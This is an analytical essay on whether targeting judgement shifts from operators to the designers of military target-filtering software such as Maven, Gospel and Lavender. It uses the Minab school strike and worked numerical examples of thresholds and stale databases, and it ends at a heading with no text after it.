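# Whether Control over Targeting Passes to the Designers of Target-Filtering Systems

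## How target filtering and operator review work, and the question about control

A target-filtering system is software that searches sensor or intelligence data and passes on only the objects or people it marks as possible targets. Armed forces use such systems because drones, satellites and radio intercepts produce far more data than analysts can look through. In operator review, an operator, usually an intelligence analyst or an officer in a targeting cell, then examines the marked items and can approve or reject each one before an attack.

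Three settings determine what reaches the operator: the data sources the software searches, the classes it can assign (such as "tank" or "militant"), and the threshold, the score an item needs before the system passes it on. People other than the operator usually choose these settings, often long before the attack. This raises the question of who really judges that something is a target: the person who approves it, the people who chose the settings, or possibly nobody.

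### The Maven Smart System

This section uses the US military's Maven Smart System as its example. The system grew out of a team that Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence. His memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), gave the team the narrow first task of producing software that would detect and classify objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State and alert analysts to them. Until then, analysts had watched the footage themselves. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reports that US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of it by 2019. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said it would start with 38 classes of object. He added in the Department of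 Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

Google, an early contractor on Maven, left after its employees protested in 2018, and the software company Palantir later became the main developer. Maven now combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In its own demonstrations, Palantir put the number of data sources above 150, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. On the screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes a weapon for each target.

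Terrill reports that US officials told the press they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. According to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day. Both figures come from officials who favour the system, and both count strikes, so they don't show how many of Maven's proposals operators rejected.

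### From sensor to strike

Suppose that a drone films a truck beside a farm building. The truck is invented, but its path is typical.

First, someone chooses to send the drone over one district rather than another. The video goes into a database with a time and coordinates, alongside records that other people made earlier, perhaps including one that lists a farm building as a weapons store. A classification model trained on hand-labelled images then compares a truck in the video with the classes it knows and scores the match, say 0.83 for "military truck". The score measures how well the truck fits what the model has learned about military trucks, not whether anyone may lawfully attack it. The truck goes on the list if the threshold is 0.80, but a threshold of 0.85 would leave it among the hours of footage that nobody watches.

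An analyst then opens the item, looks at the image and whatever else the system displays, and either rejects the truck or nominates it as a target. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the targeting process in the exercises through which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. The participants identify and locate potential targets, filter out those they may not lawfully strike, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. Maven highlights images for the analysts at the start of this process and is later used to send the strike request up the chain of command.

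The officer who approves the strike works from a list that both the software and an analyst have already narrowed. "Operator review" can involve several people in sequence, each seeing less of the original material than the one before. Review can also be quick. In a January 2023 exercise, the XVIII Airborne Corps showed that it could complete its approval procedure for sensitive targets within two hours, according to *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

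### Who decides, and when

Everyone who chooses the settings counts as a designer. Designers fall into three groups with different knowledge and powers. Developers build the classification model. They define its classes, choose its training images and usually supply a default threshold. Database owners are the agencies that hold the feeds and records and decide what to enter, correct or delete. Configuring commanders and their staff set the system up for a particular operation.

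| Step | Who decides | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Configuring commanders and intelligence staff, who direct the sensors | Before and during the operation |
| Entry in a database | Database owners | Continuously; some records may be years old |
| Classification | Developers | During development and at each update |
| Scoring | Developers, through the training of the model | During development and at each update |
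| Threshold | Developers by default; configuring commanders where the software lets them change it | Before use, sometimes during it |
| List | Configuring commanders, who choose the feeds, the algorithms and the area | Before and during the operation |
| Operator review | The operator | After the item appears on the list |
| Approval | An officer with authority over the strike | Before the attack |
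| Attack | The firing unit, which may still be able to stop | At the moment of firing |

In Maven, these groups are different organizations. Cukor said in 2017 that government analysts and engineers were cleaning up the data, a labelling company was helping the workforce prepare it, and vendors would compete to supply the algorithms. Probasco counts at least 21 private companies in the later development. The present arrangement still separates software from data. According to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, a Marine Corps message of October 2026 describes a platform that is run by a contractor and uses data owned by the Defense Department.

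Who owns the data matters because records can become outdated. According to media reports that Newsmax summarises in an explainer on Project Maven, the targets US forces hit on the first day of the Iran campaign included a school at Minab, in a building that had once belonged to a military complex.

The division between designers and operators is less clear than it looks in the table. Probasco writes that Maven lets its users choose which algorithms process the data. Anyone who makes that choice is configuring the system. Stanley says his side develops the algorithms and sends them out, and the operational community then rebuilds the process around them. At the 18th Airborne Corps, developers and soldiers revised the software together in 90-day cycles. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. So remote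 engineers did not settle everything in advance for this corps, at least during exercises. It is harder to establish who sets Maven's thresholds. Probasco deliberately left out operational details because US forces still use the system.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, which means it gives analyses or recommendations to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without that person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the same distinction in *Frequently asked questions*, which says that an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, needs no further human intervention to select and engage a target.

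A decision-support system and an autonomous weapon can share most of their parts, including the same model, classes and threshold. They differ because a decision-support system leaves room for a person to reject a listed target before the attack. This difference is real if the person examines the target and could reject it. If the person approves whatever appears, the system works more slowly than an autonomous weapon but produces close to the same result.

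Nadibaidze and colleagues raise this worry, writing that people in fast-moving operations may become "rubber stamps". They also distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in some cases the software appears to weaken it. They say international debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, although decision-support systems may have more influence on how militaries use force.

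### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a London organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 with autonomous weapons in mind. (Article 36 is also the provision of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons.) The organisation's background paper *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) bases the phrase on two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who only presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Humans must therefore have some control, and that control must be substantive. The word "meaningful" marks this threshold, and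 Article 36 left states to negotiate exactly where it lies.

The full phrase is "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and the last three words have a legal purpose. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, places its duties on human beings. Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target and weigh the harm to civilians in the circumstances at the time. The NGO Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden the meaning of "an attack" until a single human decision covered many strikes over a wide area and a long time. The law would still formally apply, but nobody would judge each strike.

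Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, draw a strict conclusion from this. They accept that many people, including designers, contribute to control at different points. But they argue that control over an attack must exist at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone must make a legal judgement, and that orders from a higher commander cannot replace it. Moyes was then Article 36's managing partner, so the paper shows how people close to the organisation understood the phrase. Both papers concern autonomous weapons, but the person at the "fire" button could equally be an operator with a list from a decision-support system.

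### Two claims, and a third possibility

According to the relocation claim, the designers exercise the real judgement when operators see only machine-selected targets.

1. An operator who works from the list can approve or reject only what is on it.
2. The settings determine what is on it, and they also shape most of what the operator learns about each item, including its label and the records that appear beside it.
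3. Under pressure of time, and with no independent source to check against, operators mostly approve what the system has marked.
4. Which attacks take place therefore depends mainly on the settings and only slightly on the operators.
5. Real judgement lies with the people whose choices make that difference, and those people are the designers.

Much depends on whether operators really have so little time. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make a thousand decisions an hour. At that pace, a cell of 20 could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time. Because that pace is a goal, the 72-second figure doesn't show how much time operators have now.

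The sufficiency claim is that operator review keeps attacks under human control no matter who chose the settings. The best version of this claim is compatible with the settings being important.

1. In a decision-support system no attack follows from the list alone, because a person must approve it.
2. Commanders have always depended on scouts, analysts and maps that showed them part of the field, and nobody concludes that the scouts decided on the attack.
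3. If the system wrongly lists an item, the operator can reject it, and can draw on other intelligence to do so.
4. If the system wrongly omits an item, no attack on that item follows from the list.
5. The settings can therefore propose an attack but never bring one about, and the people who decide on it remain legally responsible.
6. The attack is under human control.

Those who build and use Maven take this view. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that people double-checked Maven's recommendations before more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, as Nadibaidze and colleagues recount. These statements establish that the procedure includes a check, but not how good the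 check was. The point about omissions is also incomplete, because Maven marks no-strike zones as well as targets. If a school lacks the blue box that marks such a zone, operators lose a reason to stop a strike.

Both arguments assume that someone always controls an attack, but it may be that no one does. A person who influences an attack controls it only if they can foresee, at least roughly, what their choices will lead to and can act on that foresight. A developer who sets a default threshold affects thousands of later lists without knowing the districts, the weather or the people in them. A database owner may have recorded the farm building without an attack in mind. The commander who configures the system knows the operation but took the model and the records from others. All three helped put the truck on the list without assessing the truck itself, so if the operator approves it without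 examining it, nobody has assessed it.

Nadibaidze and colleagues describe "distributed agency" among people and machines, with several connected systems working at different stages. The 18th Airborne Corps's trouble with the weather is a small example. The algorithm's performance changed although no one had altered a setting, and until the soldiers noticed, the change was nobody's decision. Once they noticed, they and the developers could correct it, so this kind of loss of control need not be permanent.

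Evidence could show which of these positions is right. If operator review is sufficient, operators should catch wrongly listed items whatever the settings. If judgement has passed to the designers, new settings should change the pattern of attacks in ways the designers foresaw and wanted. If nobody has gained the control that operators lost, the changes should surprise both designers and operators.

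## Data sources: what the system is given to look at

An operator who opens an item on the list sees only what the connected sources contain. To learn more, the operator has to look elsewhere, which takes time and requires some reason for doubt. The people who choose and maintain the sources therefore limit what any later reviewer is likely to know. They decide which feeds the system searches, how often those feeds are updated, which database prevails when two disagree, and whether a correction in one database reaches the others.

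Old records cause errors even if nobody changes the model or the threshold. Suppose 1% of a country's military sites pass into civilian use every year. After n years without a check, the share of wrong records is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 20 in every 1,000 after two years and 96 after ten. The operator's screen does not show that the list has become less accurate.

Adding sources helps operators catch mistakes only if the sources are independent. Suppose two sources each mislabel 5% of sites. If their errors are unrelated, both will mislabel the same site 0.25% of the time. If one copies its labels from the other, both will be wrong 5% of the time, and the operator will see two entries that agree. So the fact that Maven has more than 150 inputs doesn't show how many separate chances operators have to notice a mistake.

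### The authoritative database

The most important records for US targeting are in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s, and staff often enter its data by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces military intelligence for the Pentagon, is responsible for it. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in the Los Angeles Times in June, describes the Pentagon's non-public targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026. Bloomberg's reporters read the doctrine, which makes MIDB the national database for all target and no-strike lists. One wrong record can therefore put a building on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

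The Pentagon knows about these weaknesses. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, called MIDB "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon plans to replace it with a more automated database, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but the change is years late and both are now in use. At least two other systems, in which analysts comment on imagery, have historically not been connected to the authoritative database. An analyst can therefore record in one of them that a site has changed without affecting any target list.

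Updating the records takes people and time. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some targeting data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it manually. In 2017, as relations with North Korea deteriorated, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated target records there with new satellite imagery and other intelligence. They needed more than a year to update the critical ones.

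### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account is Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

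Most of what anyone outside the Pentagon knows about the causes of the strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, ordered an investigation in March, and an officer from outside the command submitted it in April. On 19 May Cooper said that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces, according to Zee News. The Pentagon had not released the report by mid-October. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would compel the Pentagon to hand it over. Until the report is released, outsiders can check the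 satellite images but not the officials' accounts of who knew what.

The images show when the school was separated from a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. In 2013 the two were in one compound. A wall was built between them at some point from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Bloomberg found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

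In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, and the note never reached the commanders, according to people familiar with the inquiry in the June Los Angeles Times article. The building came up for review several more times, but nobody updated the targeting database, so the site kept its old designation as an IRGC facility.

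Old imagery may not be the whole explanation. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using images that had not been updated in seven years, and The Free Press Journal, relaying that report, adds that the images did not show the school. But seven years before the strike was early 2019, when the walls and the play markings were already there. The image may have been older than the report suggests, or too coarse to show such details, or nobody may have compared it with the label. Newer images existed, including one from December 2025 that apparently showed many people playing in the school yard, according to 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, an account of CNN's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

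As the war approached, Pentagon leaders pressed Centcom and its analysts for targets. The analysts did not have time to update every record, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile equipment that could threaten US forces most directly. Fixed sites such as the one at Minab had low priority and remained largely unverified, according to a CNN report cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026).

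The MIDB and MARS databases both contained warnings that users had to update the information on Iranian targets before relying on it. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two sources told CNN the commanders did so for "expediency", and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

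The Minab record, with its old designation, then went into Maven with other potential targets. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, which included assessing how each one fit the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg for the September report in the Los Angeles Times. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000.

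In this account, the site entered Maven as a record that someone had already labelled, unlike the invented truck, which a classification model picked out of drone video. The school could therefore reach the list even if every image-recognition threshold was set correctly. Accounts differ on what the AI did after that. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

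Two further checks could have caught the error before the launch. The first was a review by civilian-harm staff, who map a target's civilian surroundings, assess whether noncombatants are present and propose less dangerous ways to strike. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one, and commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Nobody from it looked at the Minab site. The second check was "target vetting", an optional procedure in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this on the opening day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder says it remains unclear whether Centcom started the vetting procedure.

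### What Centcom's staff expected of Maven

Some people at Centcom expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg, but the officials could not explain where this expectation came from. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

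Palantir has an obvious interest in saying that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but two people who know its Pentagon contracts confirmed this. They added that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract. Several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some of them inside Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running.

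In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common human mistake was more likely. By September, officials involved in the investigation were listing overreliance on AI among the causes. Both statements can be true, because people can rely too much on software that works as designed if they think it performs a check that it doesn't. Nothing published so far indicates that Maven malfunctioned.

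CNN's sources describe senior commanders who were warned that the records were old, while Bloomberg's describe staff who waited for Maven to give such warnings. If both accounts are right, the necessary information was already in the Pentagon's systems, but the people who had it went ahead, and others were reassured because Maven gave no warning.

### What the case supports

Minab considerably strengthens the relocation claim, because the decisive error came years before the review. If someone had corrected the record in 2019, the school would probably never have reached the list, without anyone later in the process having to do anything unusual. Once the record was wrong, looking more carefully at the same screen would have helped little. The Free Press Journal reports that investigators reviewed the databases, images, communications and computer logs and found that the people involved had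 remained highly confident that the site was an IRGC facility. Their confidence was reasonable given the connected sources.

But it is hard to find anyone here who exercised the real judgement that the claim attributes to the designers. Before the wall went up, someone judged that the site was military, which may well have been correct at the time. Then the site changed and nobody reassessed it. The DIA left an entry in a database, and others treated it as a current assessment, but the DIA never decided in 2026 that this building should be attacked. This resembles the case in which control is lost and nobody gains it.

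One argument for the sufficiency claim is that the error was easy to detect. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that recent satellite imagery clearly showed a school, with painted walls, play areas and sports fields. A reviewer would have needed no special expertise to recognize it in a current image. There was also no need to hurry, because the school could not move and the United States chose when to begin. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from responding to an attack without time to plan.

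Two outside judgements support this view. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission also found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Defense Department declined to comment. Shanahan and the mission both assume that the review could have worked and that people chose not to do it properly.

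How well it would have worked is less certain. Bloomberg's report leaves open whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about this site, even with a full team. People also reviewed the same building several times after 2019 and left the entry in place. Shanahan has said that targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. Minab therefore supports the sufficiency claim only for reviews in which the reviewer has the skill and time to consult a source independent of the original record, and someone acts on the findings. An operator's approval is no evidence that a target is labeled correctly if the operator can see only the list and the data behind it.

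Among the designers, the available evidence points to the database owners rather than the software developers as responsible. The DIA labelled the school as a target and passed this to Centcom, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported that Centcom then created the strike coordinates from the DIA's outdated information. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the faulty information had been passed on, and they were also looking at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images.

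The commanders who configured the system also bear a large share of the responsibility, because they used records of this kind despite a warning, even though they didn't create the error. If Maven recommended a target from a ten-year-old record without showing the record's date beside it, the developers contributed to the failure too, regardless of the contract's terms on data.

### Upkeep as a form of control

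When there isn't time to check every record, the order in which people refresh a database determines which mistakes survive until the attack, though the people who maintain it rarely think of themselves as choosing targets. Before the Iran campaign, checking missile launchers before fixed sites made military sense, because a launcher can move within hours and can fire at US forces. But this order concentrated the risk of error in the records of fixed sites, where a barracks may become a school without anyone in the targeting chain noticing. Whoever chose the order could foresee that some of those records would be wrong, though not that this school's would be one of them.

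Control of this kind is slow. The North Korean update took more than a year, so a commander who has a few days before a war cannot repair several thousand records, but can leave some of them out. A rule excluding any record that carries a warning, or that nobody has checked for two years, would work much like a threshold. Setting aside the warnings amounted to choosing to admit records that carried them. Excluding such records would probably have kept the Minab site off the list for the first day, but it would also have removed other targets, perhaps many, when the Pentagon's leaders were demanding more.

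Corrections also have to be shared after an attack, and this has been done poorly. Three sources told Cohen that a third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. Centcom had also restricted the material from its interviews to a handful of officers, although that material could have helped commanders still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. A US official disputed part of this criticism and said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Even so, the knowledge that one record was badly wrong stayed with a few people, much as the analyst's remark had in 2019.

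Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They check for anything that would disqualify the target and for errors that human reviewers missed, according to a person familiar with the work who spoke to Bloomberg. That person said the functions have already caught some anomalies but did not say how many, and nobody has published how many errors the functions miss. The Pentagon introduced its own effort with AI agents in June. Some targeting experts hope for automatic comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, with anomalies sent to a person for review.

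This kind of comparison might well have flagged the school at Minab, which operated openly. It would be less likely to flag a clinic in a private house or a building that refugees occupied last week, because no public map would show them. The new checks also change the division of work that Palantir described after the strike. The government still owns the data, but developers now help decide which discrepancies an operator should see. If they set the checks to report every small discrepancy, many warnings will go to commanders, who set aside the ones they had in February.

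## Classes and thresholds: how settings produce the list

The record of the school at Minab already had a label when it entered Maven. In other cases the software has to assign the label from drone video, intercepted calls or phone locations, and the list then depends on the software's classes and threshold.

### From a legal category to a class

The law defines targets by criteria that no sensor records. A statement on data technologies by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) gives a fairly standard version of them. Analysts may designate an object as a target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and a person if they belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in hostilities.

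A camera can't detect whether an object makes an effective contribution to military action, so developers need a substitute that it can detect. They pick a class such as "tank" and train a model on labelled pictures of it, so resemblance to those pictures replaces the legal question.

This translation causes few problems for tanks. A tank is military by nature, so nearly everything correctly classed as a tank is a lawful target, with rare exceptions such as a tank in a museum. Trucks are harder because the same truck may carry shells one day and flour the next. "Militant" is harder still because membership of an armed group has no visible form, so developers have to infer it from whom people call, where they go and which lists they appear on.

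A system can therefore list the wrong item in two ways. It can classify a civilian truck as military, and engineers can estimate how often this happens by comparing the model's outputs with the labels. It can also place an item correctly in a class that includes things nobody may lawfully attack. Testing the model against its labels won't reveal the second error, because the labels contain the same error.

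The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), an Israeli system that lists buildings and other structures, may be an example. According to media reports summarised by Human Rights Watch (2024), one of its categories is "power targets". Intelligence analysts quoted in those reports describe these as civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. If that description is right, a building could fit the class and still be an unlawful target. The IDF says its procedures require every target to meet the legal definition.

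Commanders also need to know how many civilians an attack would endanger, and software has to estimate this indirectly too. Fourteen months into the Gaza war, a soldier told the Washington Post how his unit made this estimate for about 50 buildings. Analysts counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower to get the number of people in a district, then divided that by the number estimated to live there. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

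Suppose that 400 people live in a district and 160 of them have stayed, but only half of those who stayed have a working phone. The software counts 80 people and reports 20%, so the light is green although 40% of the residents are still there. The soldier complained that the formula ignored children without phones and people whose phones were switched off or out of power. Human Rights Watch adds that Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, so many phones could not be charged. A stricter limit of 15% would have kept this building from being cleared for attack, but the count would still have been half the true number.

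### What the threshold trades

Lowering a threshold puts more lawful targets on the list, but also more false alarms (items the operator's side may not lawfully attack). Raising it does the reverse. No setting eliminates both false alarms and missed lawful targets unless the model separates the two groups perfectly.

In an invented example, a system searches 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. With a strict threshold, it finds 80% of the lawful targets and wrongly lists 1% of everything else. With a loose threshold, it finds 95% and wrongly lists 5%. An operator then reviews the list and approves 95% of the lawful items and 20% of the unlawful ones. A more careful operator approves the same share of lawful items but only 5% of the unlawful ones. Each operator has 600 minutes for the review.

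| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful targets listed | 80 | 95 |
| Unlawful items listed | 99 | 495 |
| Length of the list | 179 | 590 |
| Lawful targets approved | 76 | about 90 |
| Wrongful approvals, first operator | about 20 | 99 |
| Wrongful approvals, careful operator | about 5 | about 25 |
| Review time per item | 3.4 minutes | 1 minute |

Even on the strict list, with its false-alarm rate of 1%, more than half the items are unlawful, because unlawful objects outnumber lawful ones by 99 to 1. The share of mistakes on a list depends on how rare lawful targets are, which neither the designers nor the operator can choose. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were lawful targets, the first operator would still wrongly approve about 20 objects from the strict list and correctly approve fewer than 8.

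Moving from the strict to the loose threshold gains about 14 lawful targets. With the first operator, it also adds 79 wrongful approvals, between five and six for each target gained. With the careful operator, it adds about 20. Judging whether a loose threshold is tolerable therefore requires knowing who reviews the list.

The number of wrongful approvals is a product:

wrongful approvals = unlawful objects × filter's false-alarm rate × operator's rate of wrongful approval

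With the strict threshold, the first operator makes 9,900 × 0.01 × 0.20, or about 20, wrongful approvals. Halving either rate halves that number, so both the designers and the operator can reduce it. The careful operator makes 25 wrongful approvals with the loose list, about as many as the first operator makes with the strict one. For this kind of error, at least, good review and a strict filter can each make up for the lack of the other.

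The formula understates wrongful approvals because it treats the two rates as independent. The loose list leaves one minute to review each item, compared with 3.4 minutes for the strict list. If the shorter review doubled the first operator's rate of wrongful approval to 40%, the loose list would produce 198 wrongful approvals, ten times as many as the strict one. Experiments with reviewers can measure this effect. Whoever lowers the threshold also reduces the time available to review each item, unless someone adds staff.

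The real benefit of a stricter threshold may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the 99 unlawful items that get past a strict filter are the ones that look most like lawful targets. An operator who examines the same images as the model will probably find these items harder to judge than the average unlawful object, so the operator's error rate may rise as the filter's falls.

A threshold also discards information. If the threshold is 0.80, items with scores of 0.81 and 0.99 both go on the list, and they look equally certain unless the screen shows the scores. Former officials told the Washington Post that something similar happened in Israeli intelligence. An analyst could click through to the data behind a prediction, but the reports for senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one former official said that "everything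 was treated as the same."

### Errors that review cannot reach

The strict filter leaves out 20 lawful targets and the loose one leaves out 5. An operator with perfect judgement and unlimited time could eliminate wrongful approvals, but could approve at most 80 lawful targets from the strict list, because the operator doesn't know that the other 20 exist. Only people who can change the settings, or who have another source of intelligence, can address the omissions.

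A missile launcher that the system fails to list can still fire, so the sufficiency claim is wrong to treat omissions as harmless because they don't lead the operator to attack anyone. But an omission endangers the operator's own side, or civilians that side is defending, while a wrongful approval endangers someone whom the law protects.

This difference may push commanders towards loose thresholds. Commanders learn of an omission at once when an unlisted launcher fires on their troops, but they may never learn that a house they approved for a strike was wrongly listed, because someone would have to investigate who was inside.

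Omissions from the list also affect where force is used. A system that tracks phones will find militants who use them, along with people who have been given a militant's phone, but it will tend to miss militants who send messages by courier. Attacks will then fall mostly on phone users, even if no one decided that militants who use couriers are less dangerous and the operator handles every listed item correctly.

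### How much of the selecting the filter does

One way to compare the filter with the operator is to count how many times each halves the number of objects. The filter reduces 10,000 objects to 179, which takes about 5.8 halvings. The first operator then approves about 96 of the 179, which is 0.9 halvings. By this count the filter does almost seven-eighths of the selecting, and a defender of the relocation claim could reasonably say that the operator only completes a selection the filter has mostly made.

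The obvious objection is that most of what the filter discards would never have been considered a target. If the drone's video is full of goats, sheds and family cars, discarding them involves no judgement about targets.

The calculation can be adjusted for this. Suppose 9,000 of the objects are obviously harmless and the filter lists none of them. Removing them accounts for 3.3 of the filter's 5.8 halvings. The other 2.5 come from narrowing down the 1,000 objects that someone might plausibly take for a target, which is still well above the operator's 0.9.

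Halvings only measure how much a step removes, though, so a filter that deleted items at random could also score well. A better measure is how much each step improves the odds that an item is lawful. Of the 1,000 plausible objects, 100 are lawful and 900 are not, so the odds start at 1 to 9. After the strict filter they are 80 to 99, about 7.3 times better. The first operator improves them by a further factor of 4.75 (95% divided by 20%). The careful operator improves them by a factor of 19.

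So the objection partly succeeds. In the hard cases, the careful operator tells lawful from unlawful items better than the strict filter does, and the first operator does so less well than the filter, although both use the same software. How much of the judgement lies with the designers depends on the quality of the review, and cannot be inferred from the fact that the filter came first.

### Lavender: the labels

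The best-known dispute about such settings concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying people. Abraham (2024) described it in *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

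Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a closely related tool, uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the algorithm a set of people whom the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group, and leave everyone else unlabelled. The algorithm identifies features the suspects share and searches for them in the rest of the population. According to the Washington Post's sources, a person's score could go up if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

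With this method, the unlabelled group contains civilians as well as militants nobody has found yet, so the training data include no confirmed civilians. This matters for setting a threshold because the developers can't simply count how many civilians the model wrongly marks. They would need a separate investigation to estimate the false-alarm rate, which the invented example assumed.

The features can also become less useful for identifying militants while the settings stay the same. Frequent changes of phone and address may have distinguished militants from other people in peacetime. During the war, hundreds of thousands of Gazans fled their homes, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians were changing phones all the time and giving them to friends or wives. A model trained on peacetime habits could give higher scores to a large part of the population because of how they reacted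 to the bombing.

The choice of training examples is a more basic problem. A source who had worked with the military data science team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom this source did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. International humanitarian law generally treats police and civil defence workers as civilians unless they join in the fighting.

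A wrong label of this kind does more damage than the wrong record at Minab, which put one building on a list. If the positive examples include a rescue worker, the model learns to associate that worker's pattern of calls with militancy and raises the score of everyone with a similar pattern. The source argued that even someone who thought those employees deserved to die should worry that the model would then pick out civilians when applied to the general population.

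Official definitions can introduce the same bias even when developers are careful. Human Rights Watch points out that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for being members. If the developers took labels from designations like these, the model would have reproduced the policy behind them. Human Rights Watch raises this as a risk and has no evidence that Lavender's training data contained such labels.

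### Lavender: the threshold and the checks

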